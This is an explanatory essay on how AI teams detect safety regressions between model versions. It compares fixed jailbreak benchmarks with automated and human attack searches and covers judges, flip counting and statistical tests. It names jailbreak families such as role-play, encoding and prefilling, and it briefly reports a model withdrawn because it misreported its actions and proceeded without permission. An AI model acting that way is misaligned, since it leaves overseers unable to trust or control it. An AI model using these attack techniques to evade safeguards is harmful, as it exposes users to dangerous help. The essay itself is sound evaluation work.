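# Known Attacks or New Ones: What a Fixed Refusal Benchmark Can Tell a Team About Safety Regressions

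## What is a safety regression, and what are the two ways of looking for one?

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, release new versions every few months. They train each version to decline requests for harmful help, such as instructions for building a weapon or breaking into a computer network. Changes made for other reasons can weaken that training, so with every update the developer must decide whether to release the new version or hold it back. One reason to hold it back is a safety regression, which means that the new version resists a harmful request, or a kind of attack, less often than the old version did, or not at all.

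OpenAI publicly made such a decision in September 2026, when it dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026), in the Wall Street Journal report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, wrote that the company did so because the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways: it did not always tell users truthfully what it had done, and it continued with tasks without asking permission. Neither fault involves users who ask for harmful help, but a team worried about such users also compares the new version with the old one.

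A team can look for a safety regression in two ways. It can re-run a known-attack suite, a fixed and curated test set of documented attacks, on each version. It can also use attack search, in which people or software generate new attacks against the version under test.

### Jailbreaks, judges and rates

A model that refuses every plainly worded harmful request may still answer when someone rewords one. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get harmful help that the model would refuse if asked plainly. Kumari's newspaper guide to jailbreaks, *Explained*, describes the common kinds. Some ask the model to play a character who is not bound by the usual rules. Others hide the request in coded language, odd spellings or a translation, or begin with harmless questions and move towards the harmful one over several exchanges.

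*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) defines the attacker's task as finding a prompt P such that JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True, where G is the harmful goal, LLM(P) is the model's reply, and JUDGE decides whether the reply fulfils the goal. The judge may be a person, a list of forbidden or expected phrases, or another language model with written grading instructions, and much of the disagreement over jailbreak results comes from differences in how replies are judged.

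Test results usually appear as one of two rates. The refusal rate is the share of harmful prompts that the model declines to help with. The attack success rate is the share of attacks, or of harmful goals, that draw a response the judge marks as harmful. The choice between counting attacks and counting goals makes a large difference. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) counts individual attack prompts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes the common alternative, which counts a goal as lost if the judge marks any of up to K replies as harmful. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1%, the chance is 1% for a single try and about 60% for 90 tries, although the model has not changed. A success rate per goal therefore means little without the attempt budget,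 the number of tries allowed for each goal.

### Why a refusal is not the same as a harmless reply

A reply can refuse a request and still do harm, or comply without doing any, so subtracting the refusal rate from 100% doesn't reliably give the attack success rate.

| What the model does | Does it refuse? | Is the reply harmful? |
|---|---|---|
| Declines and stops | Yes | No |
| Declines in the first line, then gives the harmful substance | In form only | Yes |
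| Agrees, then writes something vague or off the point | No | No |
| Offers general, safe information in place of the instructions | No | No |
| Answers the harmful request in full | No | Yes |

Nguyen and colleagues measured how much this can distort a result. They ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models (ones whose files anyone can download) and scored the replies with several judges. One attack translated the request into a language with little training data. It succeeded on 96.0% of goals when the judge checked only for the absence of refusal phrases, but on 2.7% when a language model graded how specific and convincing the answers were. The researchers had no independent human labels, so the gap alone does not show which judge was right. However, they also read the 50 final replies from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

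The grading instructions in that experiment came from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024). The score is (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2, where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two are five-point ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores zero, and so does a willing reply that is neither specific nor convincing. Souly and colleagues also found that jailbreaks which get past a model's safety training tend to make its answers worse, which helps explain why so many apparent successes are empty. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is stricter and counts a success only when the reply gives a complete, clear answer to the harmful question. That standard suits a study of which attacks work, but it may be too lenient on the model for a release decision, since even half of a dangerous procedure can be useful to an attacker.

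The opposite error is a reply that begins with a refusal but goes on to help. A judge that looks only at the opening apology can miss it. Mazeika and colleagues included such replies when they tested judges, and found that many judges in use at the time handled such awkward cases badly.

Newer models often refuse less by design. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared older and newer releases from several developers and found that the updated GPT and Claude models refused substantially less often than their predecessors, while the newer Qwen model refused more. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) explains one such change. Where an older policy called for outright refusal, the newer one lets the model offer high-level information that would not materially help someone do harm. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google tried to reduce over-refusal, the declining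 of harmless requests, and its automated safety scores worsened. Its reviewers then read the flagged replies and judged the losses to be overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious. Google was judging its own product, but the procedure is sound. A team that sees refusals fall after an update has to read the replies before it can call the change a regression.

A successful attack on a new version doesn't always reveal a regression. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, reported in *Security Stress Test* (2026) that a public jailbreak written for the predecessor of DeepSeek-V4-Pro worked unmodified on the new model. This weakness is serious, but it isn't a regression because the older model already had it. To show a regression, a team needs results for both versions under the same conditions.

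### Three meanings of "known attack"

People who say that a model resists "known attacks" may mean any of three things.

The narrowest is the frozen prompt, an attack stored word for word and replayed unchanged. Chao and colleagues built a public repository of these, storing each prompt with the reply it drew and the number of queries needed to find it. The old jailbreak that still worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro was also a frozen prompt. Such prompts differ in how widely they work. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes a rating scale, proposed by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, that includes a score for scope. An attack that works for one specific action and cannot be adapted scores zero, and one that carries over to unrelated kinds of cyberattack without redesign scores three.

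A re-applied technique is a documented method reworded for each request or each model. In *TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), an attack method turns a harmful instruction into a new prompt, and the benchmark combines 19 such methods with 342 samples and 14 target models. The method is old, but the exact words may be new to the target. Some of these methods also revise the prompt in response to the target's answers, which makes them adaptive attacks.

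The broadest grouping is the technique family, a set of attacks that work in the same way, such as role-play, persuasion or encoding. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) sorts single-message jailbreaks into eight categories and seventeen narrower mechanisms. At this level, a new role-play scenario counts as a known attack because role-play is a known family.

A model could learn to refuse one stored prompt and still fail when a tester applies the same technique in a new prompt. It could also resist every published encoding and fail on a new one. So whether old attacks can stand in for new ones may differ between frozen prompts and attack families.

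### Building a known-attack suite

Three projects from early 2024 set the pattern for today's suites. HarmBench collected 510 harmful behaviours and ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences. StrongREJECT supplied 313 forbidden prompts and its scoring rule. JailbreakBench paired 100 harmful behaviours with 100 harmless ones on the same topics, so that a tester could notice a model that refuses everything.

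A recent successor is the October 2026 benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium that runs shared tests for AI systems. Maple and colleagues document its construction in unusual detail. They ran about 12,000 public test prompts on 12 models and kept those that drew an unsafe reply from at least two models, which showed that the prompts could elicit something harmful. They then ranked these prompts by how many models had answered safely, so that an attack would have some resistance to overcome. Two reviewers picked 24 short, direct prompts from the top 75 in each of eleven hazard categories, which range from violent crime to privacy, for a total of 264 "seed" prompts.

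The team took all of its attacks from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions. It tried different settings of each attack on about 15 separate development prompts and three models, and kept the settings that succeeded most often. The benchmark includes twelve attacks, but the results cover only eleven because the automated judge could not handle the replies to the twelfth. Eight open-weight systems received every seed prompt both in plain words and in versions transformed by the attacks, always as a single message with no follow-up. The sample of plain seeds is smaller because the team transformed the same seeds with several attacks. MLCommons keeps the attack prompts private to limit misuse and stop developers from tuning their models to the test.

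Across all systems, the share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% on the plain seeds to 18.65% under attack. It rose most for the hazards that the systems had handled best without an attack. For violent crime, it went from 1.56% to 16.67%. Role-play and template attacks were the most effective, drawing unsafe replies in 35.7% of cases, while encoding tricks and several other categories drew them in 12.0% to 14.9%. Three of the larger systems gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues cannot yet say whether those models recognised the attacks, failed to understand the disguised requests, or answered in forms that confused the judge.

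The absolute figures should be read with caution because the judge makes errors. Against human labels, it passed 16.4% of harmful replies as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe replies as harmful. At those error rates, it would flag at least 37.9% of replies even from a model that never produced a harmful one. The overall figure under attack is only about half that, so the error rates cannot hold for the benchmark's replies as a whole. Perhaps the human-labelled set contained fewer plain refusals, which are easy to grade. Comparisons are more reliable than absolute rates because an error that affects both sides equally cancels out. However, it will not cancel if an update changes the length or format of the model's replies, as updates often do.

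The rise of 7.57 percentage points, which MLCommons calls the Resilience Gap, compares plain requests with attacked ones on the same system, not an old version with a new one. To find regressions, a developer has to run the suite on both versions with the same prompts, settings and judge, and compare the results item by item. An earlier edition of the benchmark reported a gap of 19.8 points for text systems, but Maple and colleagues warn against reading the drop to 7.57 as progress in safety, because the models, seeds, attacks and judge had all changed.

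### How an attack search works

An attack search starts from a harmful goal. The searcher writes a prompt, sends it to the model, scores the reply and revises the prompt based on the score, repeating this until an attack succeeds or the search reaches its limit on attempts. *GuardVal* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) automates the whole process. One language model writes scenarios, tests them on the target and uses each failure as feedback for the next draft, while another component detects when the drafts have stopped changing and redirects the search.

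People run the same loop more slowly but with more variety. The security company Gray Swan (2026) has a community of more than 23,000 testers who take part in ongoing jailbreak challenges, and it builds benchmarks from the techniques they find. tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* reports a similar project, in which data scientists made over 42,000 attempts to mislead models in Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba and other languages. Validation reduced these to 4,216 fixed tests. Many tests in today's suites were first found by searching for new attacks.

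A search for new attacks can also start from known ones. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a search that starts from more than 60 publicly documented techniques and combines them, with 1,000 random combinations and 500 guided by experts for each model. Many of the resulting prompts were presumably new. The aim was to find universal jailbreaks, which FAR.AI defines as attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The search found 448 on Grok 4.5, at a cost of roughly $58 for a working one, and none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. For those two models, FAR.AI gives the cost as more than $14,200. This is the right way to report a failed search, because it sets a lower limit on the effort an attacker needs and leaves open whether a longer or cleverer search would succeed.

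A team with a new version and a limited number of days before launch has to choose how much of each method to use. The choice depends on which regressions a known-attack suite detects that an attack search misses, including single negative flips (items that the old version passed and the new one fails). It also depends on which regressions a search detects that the suite misses because nobody has written the attack down yet.

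## What can a fixed set of attacks measure that a fresh search cannot?

A safety regression is a change between two versions of a model, so a team needs two measurements that differ only in the version. This is fairly easy with a known-attack suite, because the team can send each frozen prompt to both versions and compare the replies one by one. It is much harder with a fresh attack search. If searchers break the old version on 10% of harmful goals in June and the new version on 15% in September, the model may have become weaker or the searchers more skilful, and the team can't tell which from the two percentages.

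### Comparing two attack success rates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give two conditions in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that together make such a comparison sound. They treat a measured attack success rate as an estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds, under stated conditions, on a harmful goal drawn from a defined range of goals. The first condition, conceptual coherence, requires that the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing. The second, measurement validity, requires that each measured rate is an accurate estimate, which takes prompts that really are harmful and a judge that can recognise a harmful reply.

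They illustrate conceptual coherence with an example from medicine. No doctor would call a new treatment better because its two-year survival rate was higher than the old treatment's three-year rate, however large the trial. They argue that jailbreak research often makes comparisons of this kind. In one published experiment on Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, one attack method succeeded on 89% of harmful prompts and a rival on 31%. But the rival got one reply per prompt, while the first method got 392, eight at each of 49 sampling settings, and the researchers counted a success if the most promising reply was harmful. With 392 tries, a prompt that works only 1% of the time has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

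Chouldechova and colleagues tested repeated sampling on two sizes of Llama 2 with 100 harmful prompts, drawing 49 replies per prompt at each temperature setting (temperature controls how random the model's word choice is). About 20% of individual replies were harmful at all but the highest temperatures. The share of prompts with at least one harmful reply in 49 rose with temperature, because higher settings gave more prompts a small chance of producing one. The researchers also sent 160 prompts without jailbreaks to the smaller model, 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the prompts got at least one reply judged harmful. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88% on the same model, although with a different judge.

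An update can have the same effect as a change of temperature. Suppose the old version always fails on 20 prompts out of 100 and never on the other 80, while the new version fails on every prompt 20% of the time. With one try per prompt, both have an attack success rate of 20%. With 49 tries per prompt, the old version still fails on 20 prompts, while the new one fails on practically all of them. The new version is therefore far worse against someone who keeps trying, even though it is no worse against someone who tries once. A team should choose the number of tries before the test and report the rate for one try alongside the rate for many.

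Poorly chosen prompts can also undermine a comparison. One of the supposedly harmful prompts that Chouldechova and colleagues examined asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten prompts about political activities, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's usage policy, seven borderline and two harmless. If the developer has reduced over-refusal, the new version will answer more of the harmless prompts, and a regression test that includes them will make it seem less safe.

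The two gaps that MLCommons reported, 19.8 points and then 7.57, meet neither condition. They come from different sets of attacks, and the judges that scored the replies made different errors.

### Counting negative flips

When both versions face the same items, a team can go beyond comparing two rates and count the negative flips. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, defined the negative flip rate for image classifiers:

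NFR = (1/N) × Σ 1[old version passes item i and new version fails item i]

The sum runs over all N items, and the bracket equals 1 when both statements are true and 0 otherwise. Some later work uses the same name for a different quantity. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by the number of items that the old version passed. With 12 negative flips in 500 items, the first definition always gives 2.4%. The second gives 2.4% if the old version passed 490 of the items, but 12% if it passed only 100. Anyone reporting a flip rate should therefore state the denominator.

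Flips are common even when the overall score barely moves. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of the same image-recognition network, trained on the same data from different random starting points. Both were right on 78.3% of the test images, but on 10.4% of the images one copy was right and the other was wrong. If those disagreements split evenly, replacing one copy with the other would produce a negative flip rate of 5.2%. Language models behave similarly. In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) retrained BERT, an early language model, on seven text-classification tasks and changed only the random seed. Negative flip rates ranged from 1.95% to 11.43%. On one task, which asks whether two sentences mean the same thing, average accuracy was 86.03% both before and after retraining, but the negative flip rate was 4.17%.

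Real updates add further causes. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) compared successive open-weight models after fine-tuning them for particular tasks. From Llama 1 to Llama 2, accuracy on a test of choosing the right ending for a passage rose from 72.74% to 72.91%, but 10.27% of all items flipped from right to wrong. The update from Phi 1 to Phi 1.5 more than doubled accuracy on the same test, and only 2.47% of items flipped this way. In general, the researchers found more of these flips when the two versions were closer in overall performance, as they usually are in a minor release.

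These figures come from tasks with right answers, and none of the three studies measured refusals. The negative flip rate also cannot exceed the new version's failure rate, because every negative flip is one of its failures. A version that fails 4% of the prompts therefore cannot have a negative flip rate near 10%. Yan and colleagues allow for this by dividing the negative flip rate by (1 − old error rate) × new error rate, the rate expected if the two versions' errors were unrelated.

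The closest parallel to jailbreaks comes from work on images altered to fool a classifier. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) took seven classifiers trained to resist such attacks and treated each pair as an old and a new version. They ran the same attack algorithm afresh against each model on 2,000 test images, allowing only small pixel changes. They counted a robustness negative flip when the attack failed against the old model but succeeded against the new one. Even when the new model was more robust on average, these flips affected roughly 2% to 6% of the images. In one update, the model's error rate under attack fell from 41.55% to 40.65%, but 6.30% of the images became newly vulnerable.

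A paired comparison can use new attacks if the goals are fixed and the same search runs against both versions of the model. However, a "pass" then means only that the search found no successful attack, which is less definite than seeing one fixed prompt fail.

Angioni and colleagues also tried a training method meant to prevent ordinary negative flips by making the new model imitate the old one wherever the old one was right. In the same update, training this way without any attacked images reduced flips on unaltered images from 3.34% to 1.20% but raised robustness flips from 6.30% to 26.10%. By the same reasoning, a language model's flips on plainly worded harmful requests are a poor guide to its flips under attack, so the suite needs both kinds of prompt.

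Running only the items most likely to flip would save money, but nobody has a reliable way of picking them. Sheng and Lu tested several possible warning signs on question answering, mathematics and programming, across five updates within model families and one larger jump. They scored each sign by how often it ranked a flipped item above an unflipped one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The old version's confidence in its answer, which is available before the new version runs, scored 0.74 to 0.84 on one multiple-choice test across the five updates, but only 0.44 to 0.64 on one of the programming tests. Signs that compare the two versions' outputs helped more with programming and harder mathematics, and no sign was best everywhere. The study did not cover refusals, but its results don't support cutting a safety suite down to the prompts that look risky.

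### A worked comparison of two versions

Suppose a suite has 500 attack prompts, and every reply is either a refusal, which passes, or a harmful answer, which fails. The old version fails 10 prompts and the new version fails 20, so the refusal rate falls from 98% to 96%. If the team treats the two runs as independent samples, a standard test of two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.06. If the versions were equally safe, a difference at least this large would appear about 6% of the time, just above the conventional 5% threshold.

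But the runs are not independent samples, because they used the same prompts. The item-by-item results might look like this:

| | New version passes | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 478 | 12 | 490 |
| Old version fails | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 480 | 20 | 500 |

McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, leaves out the 486 prompts on which the versions agree and uses only the 14 that flipped, 12 for the worse and 2 for the better. If the update had made the model neither safer nor less safe, each flip would be equally likely to go either way. The chance of two or fewer flips in a given direction would then be (1 + 14 + 91) / 2^14, or 106 in 16,384. Doubling this to allow for a change in either direction gives a p-value of about 0.013, which is much stronger evidence of a regression than 0.06.

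Other patterns of flips could have produced the same totals. With 10 negative flips and no positive ones, the p-value would be about 0.002. With 20 negative and 10 positive, it would be about 0.10. The refusal rates are 98% and 96% in every case, so only the item-by-item results distinguish the patterns.

Pairing also makes the test more precise. With b negative flips, c positive flips and n prompts, the standard error of the difference in failure rates is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n. For the results in the table, the standard error is 0.74 percentage points, compared with 1.08 for independent samples. A team that used different prompts for each version would need about twice as many prompts for the same precision.

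Now suppose 12 prompts flip each way. Both versions fail 20 prompts and refuse 96% of the time, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of 1, but 12 attacks that the old version resisted now work. If those attacks obtain help with weapons and the 12 that stopped working obtained insults, the new version is more dangerous. The team has to look at which prompts flipped to see this, because the refusal rate and the test depend only on how many flipped each way.

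The team should also be careful with small numbers and related prompts. Even if all flips go in the same direction, McNemar's test needs at least six to give a p-value below 0.05. Five give 0.0625. The test also assumes that prompts flip independently, which is doubtful if the suite wraps 25 harmful requests in 20 attack templates. A new weakness to one template could flip 25 prompts at once, and the test would count them as 25 independent flips. Grouping the results by template or technique family guards against this.

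A pass-or-fail count also misses changes of degree, such as a vague harmful answer becoming a detailed one. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest scoring each item's two outputs and subtracting the old score from the new. But counting every drop as a regression flags too many items. In their test on conversation summaries, 48.96% of items scored lower with Llama 2 than with Llama 1, although the average score rose slightly. A team that uses graded harm scores needs to decide in advance how large a change counts as a regression.

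### Flips that happen by chance

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same version can refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. If a version fails a prompt with probability p, two runs of that version will produce a negative flip with probability p × (1 − p) and a positive flip with the same probability, so sampling noise creates flips in both directions at the same average rate. McNemar's test accounts for this when used to detect an imbalance, but it can't identify which of the 12 negative flips are real.

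Noise alone could produce the example with 12 flips each way. If 50 of the 500 prompts succeeded 40% of the time and the other 450 never did, every run would have about 20 failures, and any two runs would differ by about 12 flips in each direction, with no change in the model. To check for this, the team has to run the old version again and compare its two runs. If they also show about 12 flips each way, the update has probably changed little. If they show only one each way, the update has opened some weaknesses and closed others.

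Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, measured how misleading single runs can be. He gave 2,000 multiple-choice questions to successive versions of two small open-weight models, asking each question ten times. For each question, he then compared the change in the share of correct answers with the change expected from noise. For the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, he also ran each version once with randomness turned off, as many benchmarks do. The single runs showed 329 flips, of which 83, or 25%, were not reliable changes by his measure. They also missed 179 of the 425 questions that had reliably changed, or 42%. (The abstract gives the first figure as 25% of unchanged questions, but 83 is only about 5% of those.)

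The true share of noise may be higher, because Cacioli applies one threshold to all questions. For the Llama models, a change of two correct answers in ten passes it. A question that both versions answer correctly half the time would show a change that large by chance in about half of all comparisons. He acknowledges that his method is an approximation and that noise varies with difficulty. The questions also test knowledge rather than refusal, and a well-defended model may fail most attack prompts so rarely that ten runs show no failures.

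A recommendation in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (Luo and Gowda, 2026) has the same weakness. Luo and Gowda drew up to five replies per prompt from several small models and counted a prompt as broken if any reply was harmful. The number of broken prompts rose with each added reply, but most of the increase came within about three replies, which they suggest is often enough for an audit. They used simple rules to judge the replies, and some of the models had little safety training. If a model fails on a given prompt 1% of the time, three replies have only a 3% chance of revealing the failure.

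A sensible procedure is to run the whole suite a few times on both versions, then repeat the prompts whose results differed many more times on both. Only the repeats should count in the comparison, because the first runs were used to pick the prompts. Even ten runs on each version can confirm only a large change. If the old version never fails in ten runs, the new one has to fail at least five times before Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a p-value below 0.05. But if the old version refuses a prompt ten times out of ten and the new version answers it ten times out of ten, that is a regression beyond reasonable doubt, even if it is the only one in the suite. The team can make this comparison because a frozen prompt lets it repeat exactly the same attack on both versions.

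Re-running the old version does not measure the chance involved in training. Yan and colleagues found that the negative flip rate fell from 6.44% to 1.70% when the old and new versions each averaged the outputs of several separately trained networks. This suggests that many flips come from chance differences between training runs. They still count as regressions in a released model, because its users will meet them every time, but the developer may find no deliberate change that explains them.

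### When the judge treats the versions differently

A judge can create an apparent regression when none exists. Chouldechova and colleagues show how with a simple formula. Let α be the true attack success rate, TPR the share of harmful replies that the judge flags, and FPR the share of harmless replies that it flags by mistake. On average, the measured rate is then:

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In their example, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each, yet the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge flags 76% of harmful and 16% of harmless replies from the first system, but 90% and 30% from the second. Equal accuracy does not guarantee a fair comparison, because the judge can be too lenient with one system and too strict with the other.

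If the team knows the judge's error rates for each version, it can recover the true rate as (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR), which gives 50% for both systems here. People have to label a sample of replies from each version to estimate the error rates. Labels from the old version alone aren't enough if the new version writes differently. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two kinds of judge often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for harm but rarely made this error with other models.

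False alarms matter most when real failures are few. In the worked example, the rise from 10 failures to 20 could come entirely from the judge's false-alarm rate going from 2% to 4%, even if both versions were perfectly safe. McNemar's test would not catch this, because the judge's errors would be counted as negative flips. But pairing does show the team which replies to check by hand, and with 14 flips, one person can read all 28 replies in an afternoon. That person should also read replies to a sample of the prompts that both versions passed, in case the judge is missing harmful ones.

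The judge may also change between tests, especially if it is a hosted model that another company updates. The scores for the old and new versions of the tested model are then no longer comparable. A team that has kept the old version's replies can score both sets with the current judge.

### Prompts chosen because they worked

Most attacks enter a known-attack suite because they once succeeded against some model. This makes them useful, but it biases a comparison between the old and new versions if that model was the old version.

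Suppose a team tries 1,000 candidate prompts once each on the old version. A hundred of them work 90% of the time and the other 900 work 5% of the time. About 135 will succeed, 90 from the strong group and 45 from the weak one, and the team keeps those prompts. If it sends them to the same version again, only about 83 will work. The attack success rate has fallen from 100% to 62%, although the model hasn't changed. If the second run had been on a new version, the team might have reported that the update fixed more than a third of known attacks.

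A team can just as easily create the opposite bias by keeping only the attacks that the old version resisted in its last test, to check that they stay blocked. If each still has a 2% chance of working, a suite of 500 will produce about 10 failures on an unchanged model, and all of them will look like regressions. Cacioli's results show both patterns. Among the Llama questions that the old version rarely got right, 163 reliably improved and none got worse. Among those it nearly always got right, 105 got worse and none improved. He attributes the asymmetry to regression toward the middle, since scores near the bottom have little room to fall and scores near the top have little room to rise.

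Rerunning the old version after choosing the prompts removes the part of the bias that comes from lucky or unlucky tries, but it can't fix a one-sided collection of prompts. If a suite contains only attacks that reliably break the old version, it cannot detect a regression, because a negative flip requires a prompt that the old version passed. Any successor will look at least as good. To detect regressions, a suite needs many attacks that the old version resists, including attacks that worked on earlier versions before the developer fixed them. If a team removes these because every recent model passes them, it loses the prompts most likely to reveal that a fix has stopped working.

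Attacks found on other models are a fairer source, since neither version influenced the choice. MLCommons requires that a prompt work on at least two models, which avoids tying the suite to one developer's weaknesses but leaves out attacks that work on only one model. The bias returns when a team searches for attacks on the new version and then replays the successful ones on the old. The new version fails all of them because that is how they were chosen, so the old version will nearly always look safer. Before calling these attacks regressions, the team should repeat them on both versions and search for attacks on the old version for just as long.

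## How can a search for new attacks miss a regression that old attacks show?

A team that searches for attacks on both versions with equal effort can still miss a regression that a few old prompts would reveal. The search may rarely try the technique that has started working again, or it may be strong enough to break both versions, which hides the difference between them. If the search has become weaker since the last release, it can also make a less safe model look as safe as before.

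### Techniques that a search rarely tries

Suppose attacks from an old technique family used to fail, but after an update they succeed 40% of the time. A known-attack suite with 20 prompts from that family will almost certainly reveal the change, because the chance that the new version resists all 20 is 0.6^20, or about 1 in 27,000. On average, eight prompts will succeed, and eight negative flips with none in the other direction give a p-value of about 0.008 in McNemar's test.

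An attack search that makes 500 attempts, each with a 0.5% chance of using the family, does much worse. Each attempt has a 0.005 × 0.4 = 0.002 chance of being a successful attack from the family, so the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.998^500, or about 63%. About 8% of such searches never try the family. Raising the chance to 95% takes about 1,500 attempts, and the search will still find only about three successes from the family, which the team may overlook among the others. Reserving six attempts for the family would give the same 95% chance.

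These figures assume that tries succeed independently and that the 20 prompts in the suite are typical of the family. If the developer trained the new version on those prompts, all 20 may fail while other prompts in the family work.

A share as low as 0.5% is plausible because automated searches tend to repeat attacks that have already worked. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained one small open-weight model to attack another. In each round, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful goals, a judge marked the replies, and the training made successful attacks more likely. After every second attacker update, Tava trained the target to refuse attacks that had worked. Tava did three runs, each with 24 attacker updates.

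To measure variety, Tava converted each attack into a vector representing its meaning and averaged the distances between attacks on the same goal. By the end, this average had fallen by 37% to 39% in all three runs. Meanwhile, the share of goals for which the first attack succeeded rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. The attacks had also grown longer, and longer attacks tend to score as more alike on this measure. Among attacks of similar length, variety fell by 28% to 32%.

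The mix of techniques also changed. Fictional and hypothetical framings made up 14.4% of successful attacks early in training and 63.2% at the end. Obfuscation, such as encodings and deliberate misspellings, fell from 0.6% to 0.1%, and false claims of authority fell from 0.7% to almost nothing. A family of techniques can disappear from the successful attacks because it rarely works or because the attacker rarely tries it, and these shares don't show which. Tava also assigned the family labels automatically, without human checks. One run kept a fairly even mix of four families, so a search doesn't have to settle on a single technique.

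Tava's follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), looks for the cause of this narrowing. Among all attacks in the earlier runs, successful or not, hypothetical framings rose from about 7% of attempts to between 41% and 74%. The narrowing did not depend on the target learning to refuse, which would have left fewer attacks that worked. In a new run where the target never changed, as in a test of a finished model, attack variety halved within 12 updates. In a matching run where the target kept learning, variety fell by only 11% in that time, though after 24 updates both runs had lost nearly half. With one run for each condition, the early difference may be partly luck.

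The reward for success is a more likely cause. In these new runs, attacks that most resembled an earlier success on the same goal succeeded 13 to 14 percentage points more often than others over the first 12 rounds. Training an attacker only to succeed therefore favours attacks close to its earlier successes. Late in the run with the unchanging target, 80% to 92% of attacks began with the same four words. The search had nearly abandoned other openings, although attacks that used them still worked 47% of the time, compared with 60% for the most common opening.

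The training formula helps explain this. For each goal, the weight given to an attack is:

A = (r − average r) / standard deviation of r

Here r is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and the average is over the group of 16 attacks on that goal. A lone success in a group gets 15 times the weight of each success in a group where 15 succeed. If all 16 succeed, none gets any weight. So once the attacker has a technique that nearly always works, finding another has little effect on what it writes next. In the three original runs, groups with a single success supplied 45% to 66% of the positive weight at the start of training but only 2% to 8% at the end.

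Researchers noticed the problem well before these experiments. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) reports that an attack generator collapsed onto a very narrow set of prompts when its reward no longer included a term for variety. One sample prompt consists only of the words "would" and "you". *DiveR-CT* (2024) describes this kind of collapse as common when an attacker is optimised only for successful attacks. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), from OpenAI, describes rewarding the attacker for prompts that differed from its past attempts. The resulting attacks were considerably more varied than those from earlier general methods, and they remained effective.

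In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), such a reward for variety slightly reduced success on the kinds of goal used in training but increased it on others. With some settings it also made training collapse, and the researchers could not explain why. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) warns that a varied set of vectors need not contain varied styles of attack or types of harm.

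For a regression test, it is therefore safer to set a minimum number of attempts for each technique family. FAR.AI spreads its attempts in a similar way by combining documented techniques at random. A search with such minimums partly serves as a known-attack suite.

Even quotas won't help if the search can't use a technique. When Anthropic compared Sonnet 5 with Sonnet 4.6, it found improvements on most measures of alignment but minor regressions in two old weaknesses. One was prefilling, where the attacker writes the beginning of the model's reply. The other was harmful system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. A search that writes only user messages would miss both regressions.

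### When the search already breaks both versions

A strong search can miss a regression because it succeeds too often. The table shows how two regressions look at different numbers of attempts, using the earlier formula for the probability of at least one success in k independent tries, 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Tries per goal | Success rate per try rises from 5% to 15% | Success rate per try rises from 0.02% to 0.2% |
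|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% → 15% | 0.02% → 0.2% |
| 10 | 40% → 80% | 0.2% → 2.0% |
| 50 | 92% → nearly 100% | 1.0% → 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 100% → 100% | 18% → 86% |

The difference in the middle column peaks at 40 percentage points, at about ten tries. At 50 tries it is less than eight points, even though each try is three times as likely to succeed as before. If the success rate per try had risen from 20% to 40%, attackers would achieve nearly every goal against both versions within 50 tries, and the results would not show the regression.

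When a model rarely fails, a search detects regressions better than a fixed suite. A suite of 500 prompts, sent once each, would produce on average 0.1 failures at an attack success rate of 0.02% and one failure at 0.2%. No team could recognise a tenfold regression from so small a difference. If a search makes 50 tries per goal, the same change raises the share of goals broken by 8.5 percentage points, and with 1,000 tries it raises the share by 68 points.

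The team should therefore choose a budget at which the search succeeds against the old version on some goals but far from all, and record how many tries each success took. If the success rate per try rises from 5% to 15%, the average number of tries needed falls from 20 to about seven. The team can see this drop even if the search eventually succeeds on every goal against both versions.

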